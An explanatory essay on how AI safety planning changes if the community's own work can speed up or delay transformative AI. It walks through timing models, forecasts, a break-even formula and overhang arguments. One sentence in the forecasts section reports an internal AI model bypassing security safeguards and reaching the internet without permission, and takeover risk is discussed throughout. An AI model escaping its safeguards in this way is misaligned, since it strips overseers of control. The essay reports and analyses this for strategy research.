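# Alignment strategy when the arrival date of transformative AI may depend on what the safety community does

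## What does it mean for AI's arrival date to depend on the people who worry about it?

Most people who work to make advanced AI safe decide where to put their time and money based on a forecast of when very powerful AI will arrive. They usually assume other people will determine that date. But people worried about AI have also founded AI companies, taken jobs in them, published research that the companies use, warned governments and campaigned for a slowdown. If any of this speeds up or delays powerful AI, a plan that treats the date as fixed leaves out the plan's own effect on it.

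A machine-learning researcher at the end of 2026 might have three offers: a research post at a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, a job on the safety team of a leading AI company, and a job with a campaign for slower AI development. She has read that AI may take over most AI research during 2027. If she treats that date as fixed, a four-year research project looks hopeless, and the company job, which starts in January, looks good. The campaign job would have almost no purpose, because its main aim is to change the date. She cannot compare the offers until she has decided, at least roughly, how far the date can move and whether her own work would move it.

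### The people and the terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters expect an even larger change. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the next few years, predicted an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution" within a decade. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing as transformative AI. The arrival date is when someone first builds transformative AI, and people in the field call their beliefs about that date their "timelines".

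People who use the word "arrival" disagree a good deal about which event it refers to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six candidates, which could occur years apart. They include the first system with a particular ability, its first effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

The safety community is the researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who work mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Its oldest activity is alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and to notice when they don't.

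Other members work with or inside the companies, especially the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. Some join safety teams there, while others test models from outside, as the evaluation group METR does, or invest in a lab they trust more than its rivals. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay of January 2025, gives the usual reasons for taking a job at a lab. Staff can study models that outsiders have not yet seen, and when little time is left, even a small shift towards caution inside a lab matters a lot.

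Advocacy is the third activity. Advocates explain the danger to the public and to officials, lobby for laws, and press companies or governments to slow down or stop.

On the fixed-date view, a person plans as if the safety community's actions don't change the arrival date. Economists would call the date exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the plan. On the movable-date view, the person plans as if those actions do change the date, which makes it endogenous. These views are two ends of a scale. Hardly anyone believes that nothing people do could affect the date, and nobody believes that the safety community alone sets it. Where a plan belongs on the scale depends on who is acting and what they are about to do.

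### Planning on a fixed date

The standard exercise is to estimate how long each strategy takes to work and rule out those that would take too long. People in AI governance were doing this in 2022, with 2030 as a dividing line. They reasoned that if AI was five to ten years away, the companies that would build it already existed and probably numbered fewer than fifteen. It therefore made sense to win over their staff and improve their internal rules. National laws looked less promising, because public opinion takes years to shift and legislators wait for it. A funder who expected AI that soon would back a decent founding team immediately instead of waiting for a better one.

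If transformative AI was fifteen to twenty years away, the order of priorities changed. Recruiting undergraduates became one of the best investments, since they would have time to become experts and recruit others. Governments would probably be building AI themselves by then, so it was worth learning to work with them. Chinese developers would be more likely to lead, so it was worth making friends among them early.

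If AI was near, the advice in this scheme was to avoid alarming the general public, because it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, and governments might respond by joining the race. That advice makes sense only if publicity can bring AI's arrival forward, yet the rest of the ranking treated the date as fixed. Nobody asked whether recruiting researchers or helping labs might also bring it forward.

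In January 2025, *The Game Board has been Flipped* reported that nearly everyone its author knew with longer timelines had moved sharply towards expecting AGI in under five years, and concluded that planners should heavily discount work needing several years. The essay told readers to take jobs in the labs, whereas the earlier reasoning had favoured winning over the labs' staff. It also recommended publicity and mass movement building, which the earlier reasoning had warned against if AI was close. The most likely explanation is that governments had noticed AI by then, so there was less reason to avoid drawing attention to it. The forecast date alone did not determine the strategy in either year.

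More careful planners replace the single date with a spread of dates. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of someone who wants a career in policy and could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective, up to 2036. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the value equal seven years of ordinary work.

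The essay then replaces the deadline with a rough distribution of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. By taking the degree, the student loses the first 15 points but gains 40% of 45, which is 18, so the degree is narrowly the better choice. Finally, the essay gives early work more weight, because fewer people are doing it and it is easier to aim at companies and politicians one can already name. It triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third, which after rescaling gives 44% before 2029, 43% up to 2036 and 13% later. The student would now lose 44 points and gain about 17 by taking the degree, and so would do better to go straight to work. The author grants that the weights may be "totally wrong", since they come from a survey that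 asked a slightly different question.

The arithmetic is sensible, and it is fixed-date planning because it assumes that nothing the student does changes the spread of arrival dates. This is a fair approximation for one student, since nobody's master's degree will noticeably delay transformative AI. It could be badly wrong for a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars, or for the head of a frontier lab.

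### What the current forecasts take for granted

Forecasts shortened abruptly in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic, a frontier lab, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, revised its views within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

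All the authors now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that the broader system will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Their methods produce central estimates ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Other close observers are less confident. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

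Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar he calls minimal AGI, meaning AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, in his terms, covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.

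Lifland and colleagues make the 2027 forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, likewise suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". Both forecasts assume that people do not hold AI back. An unconditional forecast of the arrival date also requires a guess about how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

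In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they are asking their readers to make the condition false. Jurkovic first treats the date as fixed, then as something people can change. He first uses the short forecast to rule out slow projects, because he thinks most nontechnical safety workers are doing things that will not produce results within 6 to 12 months. He argues that they should instead press the labs to slow down voluntarily, lobby California for a law or an executive order, or lobby Washington if a major incident creates an opening. All of these aim to change the forecast he started from, which is consistent as long as the forecast is treated as a baseline rather than a fixed deadline.

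Companies have begun to change their own schedules. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage of building one, until at least January 2027. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later ones. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

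Such decisions move the date less than the length of the delay might suggest, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the new measures. The group modeled the training delay as lasting six weeks and estimated that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low.

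The 14-day wait causes a longer delay if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress, because it applies again to each new model. In the forecasting model, this delays the superhuman researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, it would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. These figures are all medians of wide distributions, and the model's developers had to revise their forecasts heavily a few weeks earlier. The estimates are still useful because they show how much the delay could vary with the decision taken, from two days to five months.

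### Can it, has it, and should it?

People who argue about the movable-date view often treat three separate questions as one: whether the safety community can move the arrival date, whether it has already done so, and whether a later date would be better.

The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI are only partly relevant to the first of these. They show that whoever controls a frontier training run has some control over the date, but a campaigner or an alignment researcher has to work through a company or government that controls one.

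Whether the community has already moved the date depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI's managers stopped training after a breach of their own security. They might have done so even if no safety campaigner had ever spoken to them, or years of warnings might have made them readier to stop, and we cannot tell which from the delay alone. An answer about the past also does not settle whether the community can move the date now. Someone could consistently believe that worried people sped AI up by years when they helped to found the labs, and that their successors are now too few to shift an industry of this size.

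People can agree that the date is movable and still disagree completely about which way to move it, because they differ over values and risks. Lifland wants many years of slowdown because nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, opposes a pause because it would scare off the investors who fund current progress, and superintelligence might then never come. Wolajacy considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

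The community might affect the date through at least six channels:

- Founding labs: people who fear that someone careless will build AI first may start a company to get there before them, and so add a competitor.
- Alignment research: a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful and easier to sell.
- Joining or funding a lab: a safety-minded company gains skilled staff, money and a good name, and its rivals may hurry to keep up.
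- Warnings and forecasts: news that AI will soon be enormously powerful can attract investors and governments as well as frighten them.
- Capability tests: a public measure of what models cannot yet do gives developers something to aim at.
- Deliberate delay: laws, pauses and waiting periods hold development back, unless competitors carry on regardless or hardware piles up unused and lets progress jump once the delay ends.

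The first five would mostly bring the date forward, usually as a side effect of something done for other reasons. One job can affect the date through several channels at once. If the researcher with three offers joins the lab's safety team, she may make its models more useful and improve its reputation, but she may also persuade its managers to wait longer.

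## How does the value of an action change once the date can move?

Researchers at Oxford worked out much of the theory of planning around an uncertain arrival date in 2014 and 2015, when nearly everyone in the field expected transformative AI to be decades away. They treated the date as unknown but outside the planner's control. Their theory still helps with dividing effort between early and late arrival, which every planner has to do. It also still applies if the date can move, but the value of an action then includes one more term, for the action's effect on the date.

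### Dividing effort when the date is fixed

An hour of work against a distant danger can be worth far more in one decade than in another. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, set out the reasons. (An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future.)

Ord's reason for waiting is that people see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it without her. She would have known more if she had started later.

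Training and changes of direction are more useful the sooner they happen. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that its stages must be done in order, so hiring many people in the final year cannot finish it. He was least sure of this last reason for starting early, because examples from business suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

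In a survey of experts at the time, the median date for even odds of human-level AI was 2040. Ord therefore advised people to spend the next decade mainly on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, and to leave most technical research to the decades after that. He found it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, the period he set aside for most technical research will have been about three years instead of decades.

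Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years away. Only people working now can help if AI comes soon, but many more will have time to help if it comes later. He also assumed diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total work the problem will ever receive.

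This gives a ratio with three parts:

value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (relative probability of soon) × (relative usefulness of today's work) × (total later effort ÷ total soon effort)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate three factors. The median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though most of the colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

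In a second model, work attracts more work, so adding 1% to everything done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The result then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on total future effort. With a median of 3 for the ratio of those amounts, the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes later-work about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions, and he warned that replacing one colleague's guesses with another's could reverse the answer. The modest finding that remains is that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in either can be the right choice.

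His "soon" window ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think arrival before then is more likely than not. If we change the probability ratio from 0.22 to 2 and keep his other inputs, though they have changed too, soon-work comes out ahead in both models, by factors of 30 and 6.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that planners should spread their efforts across a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He gave it a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have an effect, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they consider arrival dates. The November forecasts imply a much larger reduction,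 since anyone who gives even odds to arrival before 2028 has to cut the value of a five-year project by at least half. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord still recommended a balanced portfolio, though he agreed that work aimed at early dates is more concrete and more neglected.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

The most detailed recent treatment is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which also published Ord's essay. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

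In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American labs very probably develops transformative AI first, and capabilities then rise very quickly. Governments have barely prepared. The safety community is rich because of its stakes in AI companies, but it doesn't have time to spend most of the money well. By 2035, China may have taken the lead, though the United States is still more likely to win, and society has had most of a decade to get used to AI at roughly the present level. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, progress after automation is probably slower, and safety researchers have had almost twenty more years to work out their approach.

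Forethought defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy given that a particular scenario happens. How likely the scenario is comes in separately. Impact takes two forms:

- Takeover impact is the cut in the risk that AI seizes control, multiplied by how good the future would be if it did not.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in a future without AI takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

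Forethought argues that averting a takeover is worth less if the world then falls to a dictator. People who argue for concentrating on early dates usually leave this out and look only at how much risk they could remove. To estimate the value of a future without takeover, two contributors, Mia and Will, each guessed four probabilities for each date: the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, of good enough values prevailing among those in charge, and of those people then reasoning and bargaining well. Multiplying the four gives that value on a scale where 1 is about the best achievable.

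| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Will's figures are far lower, mainly because he is much more pessimistic about whose values will prevail. The ratios are similar all the same. Both contributors rate 2035 highest, about 30–50% above 2027 and 55–90% above 2045. The early date loses value mainly through the danger of a small group seizing power, and the late one mainly through the greater influence of authoritarian governments. (Mia's four guesses for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would bring the upper end of the second range down from 90% to about 75%.)

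Someone working against takeover should therefore aim at the 2027 scenario if she can remove at least 30–50% more risk in it than in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably do this. Funders probably can't, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly, so they should aim closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively aim at 2045, when the world is more likely to have avoided takeover.

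The advice is based on weak estimates. According to the note, the contributors might have ranked 2027 first if they had made their guesses on another day. The method is still sound. It multiplies how much a person can change by how much that change would matter if the rest went well.

### The missing term

People can use leverage to decide which scenario to aim at, but it doesn't account for how their work changes the likelihood of each scenario. This problem came up in the LessWrong discussion of Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. One reader expected that work aimed at early dates would generally do little harm if AI came late. Another was sceptical, saying that Anthropic and others had argued they should be at the frontier to make AI safe because it might come soon, and had then pushed the frontier forward.

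Accounting for a movable date can reverse a decision, because a project that improves the outcome in both early and late scenarios can still do net harm by making the worse scenario more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and the chance of a good outcome is 50% if early and 60% if late, or 55% overall. A project that adds 1 percentage point in the early case and half a point in the late one would raise the overall chance by 0.75 points if the arrival probabilities stayed fixed. But if the project also raises the probability of early arrival from 50% to 60%, the overall chance becomes 0.6 × 51% + 0.4 × 60.5% = 54.8%, slightly lower than without the project.

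Fixed-date models exclude this possibility by treating the probability of AGI arriving in each year as fixed. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) states this assumption unusually openly. The modellers looked for the spending rate that would maximise the chance of AGI going well. For each year, they multiplied the probability that AGI arrives by the chance of success given the research and influence funders had bought by then, and summed the results, with a discount for other catastrophes. They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, compared with an actual rate of at most about 3%.

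They list as a limitation their assumption that spending does not affect when AGI arrives. To relax it, they suggest letting the arrival probabilities depend on how much influence the funders have, so that influence could push the date back. They expected this to make little difference, especially if AGI was close. But the suggestion covers only delays. One of their examples of spending on influence is investing in AI labs, at around $100 million a year, which may well bring the date forward. They do mention elsewhere that heavy spending on AI safety could draw attention to AI and attract investment in capabilities.

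Economists face a similar problem with progress in general, where the answer can reverse depending on whether the end date moves. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines moving all of civilisation's progress forward by one year while quality of life is rising. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, the advance is good because people skip a year at today's quality and get an extra year at the much higher final quality. But if a dangerous invention ends humanity, and progress brings that invention forward by a year too, the advance is bad because people lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer. He does not say which case is ours.

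For a single action that might affect AI's arrival, the general formula is:

**change in the chance of a good outcome = direct benefit + (value of a month × months of delay)**

An action's value is its direct benefit plus the months of delay it causes multiplied by the value of a month. The direct benefit is how much the action raises the chance of a good outcome if the arrival date doesn't change. The value of a month is how much that chance changes if AI arrives one month later. A speed-up counts as negative delay. On the fixed-date view, the delay is always zero, so only the direct benefit is left.

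If an action speeds AI up, the formula becomes the direct benefit minus the value of a month times the months lost. This equals zero when:

**break-even speed-up = direct benefit ÷ value of a month**

An action that brings AI forward is still worthwhile if the speed-up is shorter than the ratio of the action's benefit to the harm from each unit of time lost. If the speed-up is longer, the action does net harm. This ratio is useful because people can often judge whether a speed-up is more likely to be hours or months, even though nobody can measure it precisely. The ratio applies only if a later arrival is better. For those who think a later arrival is worse, a speed-up is a further benefit and delay does the harm.

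### Three illustrations

In these illustrations a month of delay is worth 0.1 percentage points. Neither that figure nor the others are estimates of anything real.

A researcher spends several years on an alignment project that adds 0.01 points to the chance of a good outcome. Her break-even speed-up is 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1 months, or about three days. If her findings also help companies build better models and so bring AI forward by a day, about two thirds of her contribution remains. If they bring it forward by a week, she has done more than twice as much harm as good. Even a 1% chance of a discovery that brings AI forward by a year puts her past break-even, because the expected speed-up is 0.12 months.

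Suppose the founders of a new lab are more careful than their rivals, and by leading the industry they add one percentage point, but they also bring AI forward by six months. If a month is worth 0.1 points, the net effect is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 points, so the lab is worth founding. If a month is worth 0.3 points, the net effect is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points, so it isn't. The net effect is zero when a month is worth one sixth of a point. Two people who agree about everything the lab will do could therefore still disagree about whether it should exist, because they value a month differently.

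A campaign that delays AI by one month and achieves nothing else is worth nothing on the fixed-date view, but 0.1 points on the movable-date view, as much as the direct work of ten such researchers.

| Illustration | Direct benefit | Effect on the date | Net, fixed-date view | Net, movable-date view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.01 | 3 days earlier | +0.01 | about 0 |
| Lab, month worth 0.1 | 1 | 6 months earlier | +1 | +0.4 |
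| Lab, month worth 0.3 | 1 | 6 months earlier | +1 | −0.8 |
| Campaign | 0 | 1 month later | 0 | +0.1 |

The doubtful number in the campaign's row is the month. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Akash (2022) urged safety researchers to switch to buying time. A reader called Linch replied with a rough calculation, based on perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable. On those numbers, one person could on average change the pace of capabilities about a hundred times less than the pace of alignment, so anyone who switched would need to be a hundred times better at buying time than at alignment research. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, found a similar ratio among papers from 2021, counting 533 on safety and at least 35,000 on AI in general.

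If 30,000 people contribute equally to progress, one of them brings AI forward by about 17 minutes in a year of work. A campaign that discouraged people one at a time would have to keep 2,500 of them idle for a year to delay AI by a month. Campaigners usually aim for a law or a company decision that slows thousands of people at once, and averages are little help in estimating how likely that is. The averages are more reassuring for the researcher, because even if her alignment work helped capabilities as much as an ordinary capabilities researcher's does, she would use up only minutes of her three days each year. She would have reason to worry if her work helped capabilities far more than that.

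### What the simple sum leaves out

The formula treats the direct benefit and the value of a month as separate numbers, but they depend on each other. A delay helps more if people are using the time. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* gives as the main reason for wanting a technology to arrive later that people are already reducing the risk, or soon will be, and would have time to do more.

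Cotton-Barratt's assumption of diminishing returns makes the connection exact. Suppose a month matters only because of the safety work people do in it. One researcher working for a month adds one researcher-month to the total, while delaying AI by a month when 300 people are working adds 300. An average researcher therefore breaks even if a year of her work brings AI forward by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours. In a field of 3,000 it would be about three hours. As the field grows, each member's work matters less compared with the time everyone else loses if AI arrives sooner, so a bigger safety community should be more careful about speeding AI up. Recruiting and delaying also make each other more valuable.

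Some months are also worth more than others. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives an example based on serial research time. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Enough people could do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can run at the same time but take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Bringing AGI forward by two years is then fatal, even if the researchers responsible complete all 900 parallel person-years in exchange.

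Soares uses this against people who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his view, they usually add to the work that can be done in parallel, which was never the bottleneck, and lose calendar time in exchange. In the example, losing the first year does no harm but losing any more is fatal, so a month has no single value. Soares calls the example a simplified version of his real view, and it proves only that calendar time can be the scarce resource. Whether it is depends on how much alignment work has to happen in sequence. One reader asked him for numbers, saying that other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will build AI, often far outweigh effects on the date. The reader cared most about the period between understanding roughly what AGI will look like and reaching strong superintelligence, and thought that each doubling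 of it might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If so, a month gained during that period is worth much more than a month gained before it.

Even without a sharp deadline, slow projects gain from delay. If Ord's 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives before a new book can have any effect is spread evenly over five years, each month of delay raises the book's chance of being in time by about a third of a percentage point. Someone with many slow projects therefore has more reason to want delay than someone whose work has an immediate effect. The gain shrinks if AI can finish what people have started. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme could direct AIs doing research towards the right problem, so that people wouldn't have to rely on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

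An action can also change who builds transformative AI. Hobbhahn and Räuker describe several attitudes to acceleration. Some people think anything that brings AGI closer is bad. Others accept some acceleration as a side effect, hoping that safer models will perform so well that everyone adopts them. A third group accepts it to control who gets access to the technology. Almost everyone would welcome acceleration once alignment was solved, but Hobbhahn and Räuker found none of the other three positions clearly superior. The case for accelerating to control access is stronger when other developers are more reckless.

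In the formula, the benefit of a more careful developer is part of the direct benefit, and it could account for the lab's entire 1 point in the second illustration. But delay also changes who leads. Mia guessed that China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else would be 10% if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. For anyone who thinks it matters which country leads, the value of a month should include this effect.

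Both terms depend on what would have happened otherwise. If another founder would have opened a similar lab three months later, the first founder may be responsible for much less than six months of speed-up. She also can't claim the full 1 point unless the other founder would have been less careful. She still has to decide whether to count only her own effect or the effect of everyone who reasons as she does.

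The forecast can obscure part of that comparison. As *Views on when AGI comes* points out, the date depends on how many people will be doing original AGI research, so any probability assigned to a date includes a guess about that number. Suppose forecasters expect AI in January 2030 and have already allowed for a new lab that will bring it forward by six months. Without the lab, AI would arrive in July 2030. If the lab's founder subtracts six months from the published forecast, she gets July 2029 and has counted the lab's effect twice. She might also make the opposite mistake and assume AI would arrive in January 2030 even without her lab, which would make the lab seem to have no effect on the date.

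The November 2026 forecasts exclude any substantial slowdown, so someone campaigning for a slowdown can add the delay she hopes for directly to the forecast date. Someone whose work at a lab is already part of the trend first has to remove the effect of her own work from the forecast.

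## Is a later arrival better, and how much is a month worth?

The formula requires a value for a month of delay, and the illustrations used an assumed value of 0.1 percentage points. Few people have tried to estimate the real figure. Some think it is well above zero, and others think it is negative. They disagree partly because they have different months in mind and partly because they have different views about whose lives count.

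### The case for waiting

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the risk that a year of delay removes with the risk it adds, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence. Delay reduces AI's step risk if people use the time to make AI safer, but state risks keep building up in the meantime.

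McAleese guessed that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022. He also guessed that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point of that risk, which implies that the problem takes 50 years to solve. For the state risks he used Ord's estimates, mainly 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together these come to about 0.003% a year, so by these estimates a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

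Risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delay. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about 8% over the century, compared with 10% for AI. A well-behaved superintelligence might protect people from the other dangers, which is a reason to build it first. Spread evenly, 8% a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of what McAleese expects a year of research to remove. But McAleese says only that his estimates should be right to within a factor of ten. If a year of research removes 0.1 points instead of 1, a year of delay removes barely more risk than it adds.

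Governments and the public gain time as well, which Forethought's contributors expected to make it harder for a small group to seize power.

A common reply is that the most important safety work can happen only at the end, when researchers have the dangerous systems in front of them. Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, agrees that such work is essential but denies that it is a reason to hurry, because researchers can do it whenever the endgame comes. Byrnes compares bringing the endgame forward by some years to having every alignment researcher hibernate for those years. They would do the same final work, but without anything they might have learned in the meantime.

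### Do AI assistants make the last months count for more?

A reader of Byrnes's post replied that AI systems may do most of the safety research. The year before AGI might then contain more research than all of earlier history, and a good outcome would depend on how much of it went into alignment.

In the reader's example, three companies have the best models and one of them, Anthropic, concentrates on safety, so about a third of automated research is safety research. Two years later, two more large technology companies and three startups have caught up, none of them much interested in safety, and the share has fallen to an eighth. It could be worth losing two years of human research to start automating while the share is still a third. The reader doubted the assumption that AI systems which are not yet dangerous can produce the new theoretical ideas alignment may need.

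By September 2026, AI was doing part of this work. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level in mid-August since counting began in January 2025. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the work researchers handed over. These figures cover OpenAI's research in general, but if safety research is similar, AI is speeding up experiments much more than decisions about what to work on.

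Byrnes lists several things that extra workers can't hurry. Clarifying a confused concept may take years, and persuading a whole field can take longer, as it did with plate tectonics. Large software tools need repeated building and testing. Endgame researchers will also be short of time, because a less careful rival may release its own system if they wait. They may find that a model deceives its users and not know how to fix it, or conclude that the whole design is wrong too late to start again. AI agents have eased some of these problems since 2023, especially in building tools, but they don't make rivals more willing to wait.

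Even if late months are worth far more than early ones, that alone is no reason to hurry. If the endgame lasts a year whenever it starts, starting sooner removes early months without adding late ones. Hurrying helps only if it makes the endgame longer, puts more careful people in charge of it, or saves people who would die during the delay. After another reader objected that hardly anyone holds the crude view Byrnes was attacking, he added a reply to people who think, mainly because of overhang, that the endgame will go better if it comes sooner.

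### The overhang argument

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that many at the company thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines and a slow takeoff.

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave two reasons for this preference: developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and there would be less of a "compute overhang". AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to.

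*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) set out the strongest case that its two authors, neither of whom worked at OpenAI or fully agreed with it, could make for the company's view. The part about overhang goes like this:

1. More computing power makes AI more capable, and chips improve every year.
2. If developers stop training larger models while chips go on improving, unused computing power builds up.
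3. When they start again, they can use all of it at once, so capabilities jump instead of climbing steadily.
4. A jump leaves less time at each level of ability, including the levels just short of dangerous, where researchers and regulators learn most.
5. A delay therefore gains early months and loses late ones, which are worth more.

One reader of the post guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three later, because hardware accounts for only about half of progress. Another guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. If both are right, the pause would gain six early months and lose the equivalent of thirty. At that ten-to-one ratio, a six-month pause does net harm if it shortens takeoff by more than about 18 days.

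The post concedes that a late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be better still. Its case depends on slow takeoffs being more likely if AGI comes soon. One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that hurries is certain to lose early months but may not gain later ones.

The argument also depends on hardware improving during the delay. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an externally caused pause followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and resumed in earnest only in 1963, when someone fitted a car with a jet engine. Records then rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Nuclear power is a more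 typical case. Its advocates think lighter regulation could make reactors about ten times cheaper, whereas returning fully to the 1960s trend would make them about a million times cheaper.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. A halt to AI would also slow chip development, because AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips. Investors and students would move to other fields during the halt. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, when scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments, strict guidelines replaced it.

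*Against "argument from overhang risk"* also argues that many people who worry about overhang already expect the final stretch before superintelligence to last only a couple of years. A pause would shorten that stretch only if developers could use up the overhang in much less time, which is unlikely if they also have to recruit staff, improve algorithms and build new infrastructure.

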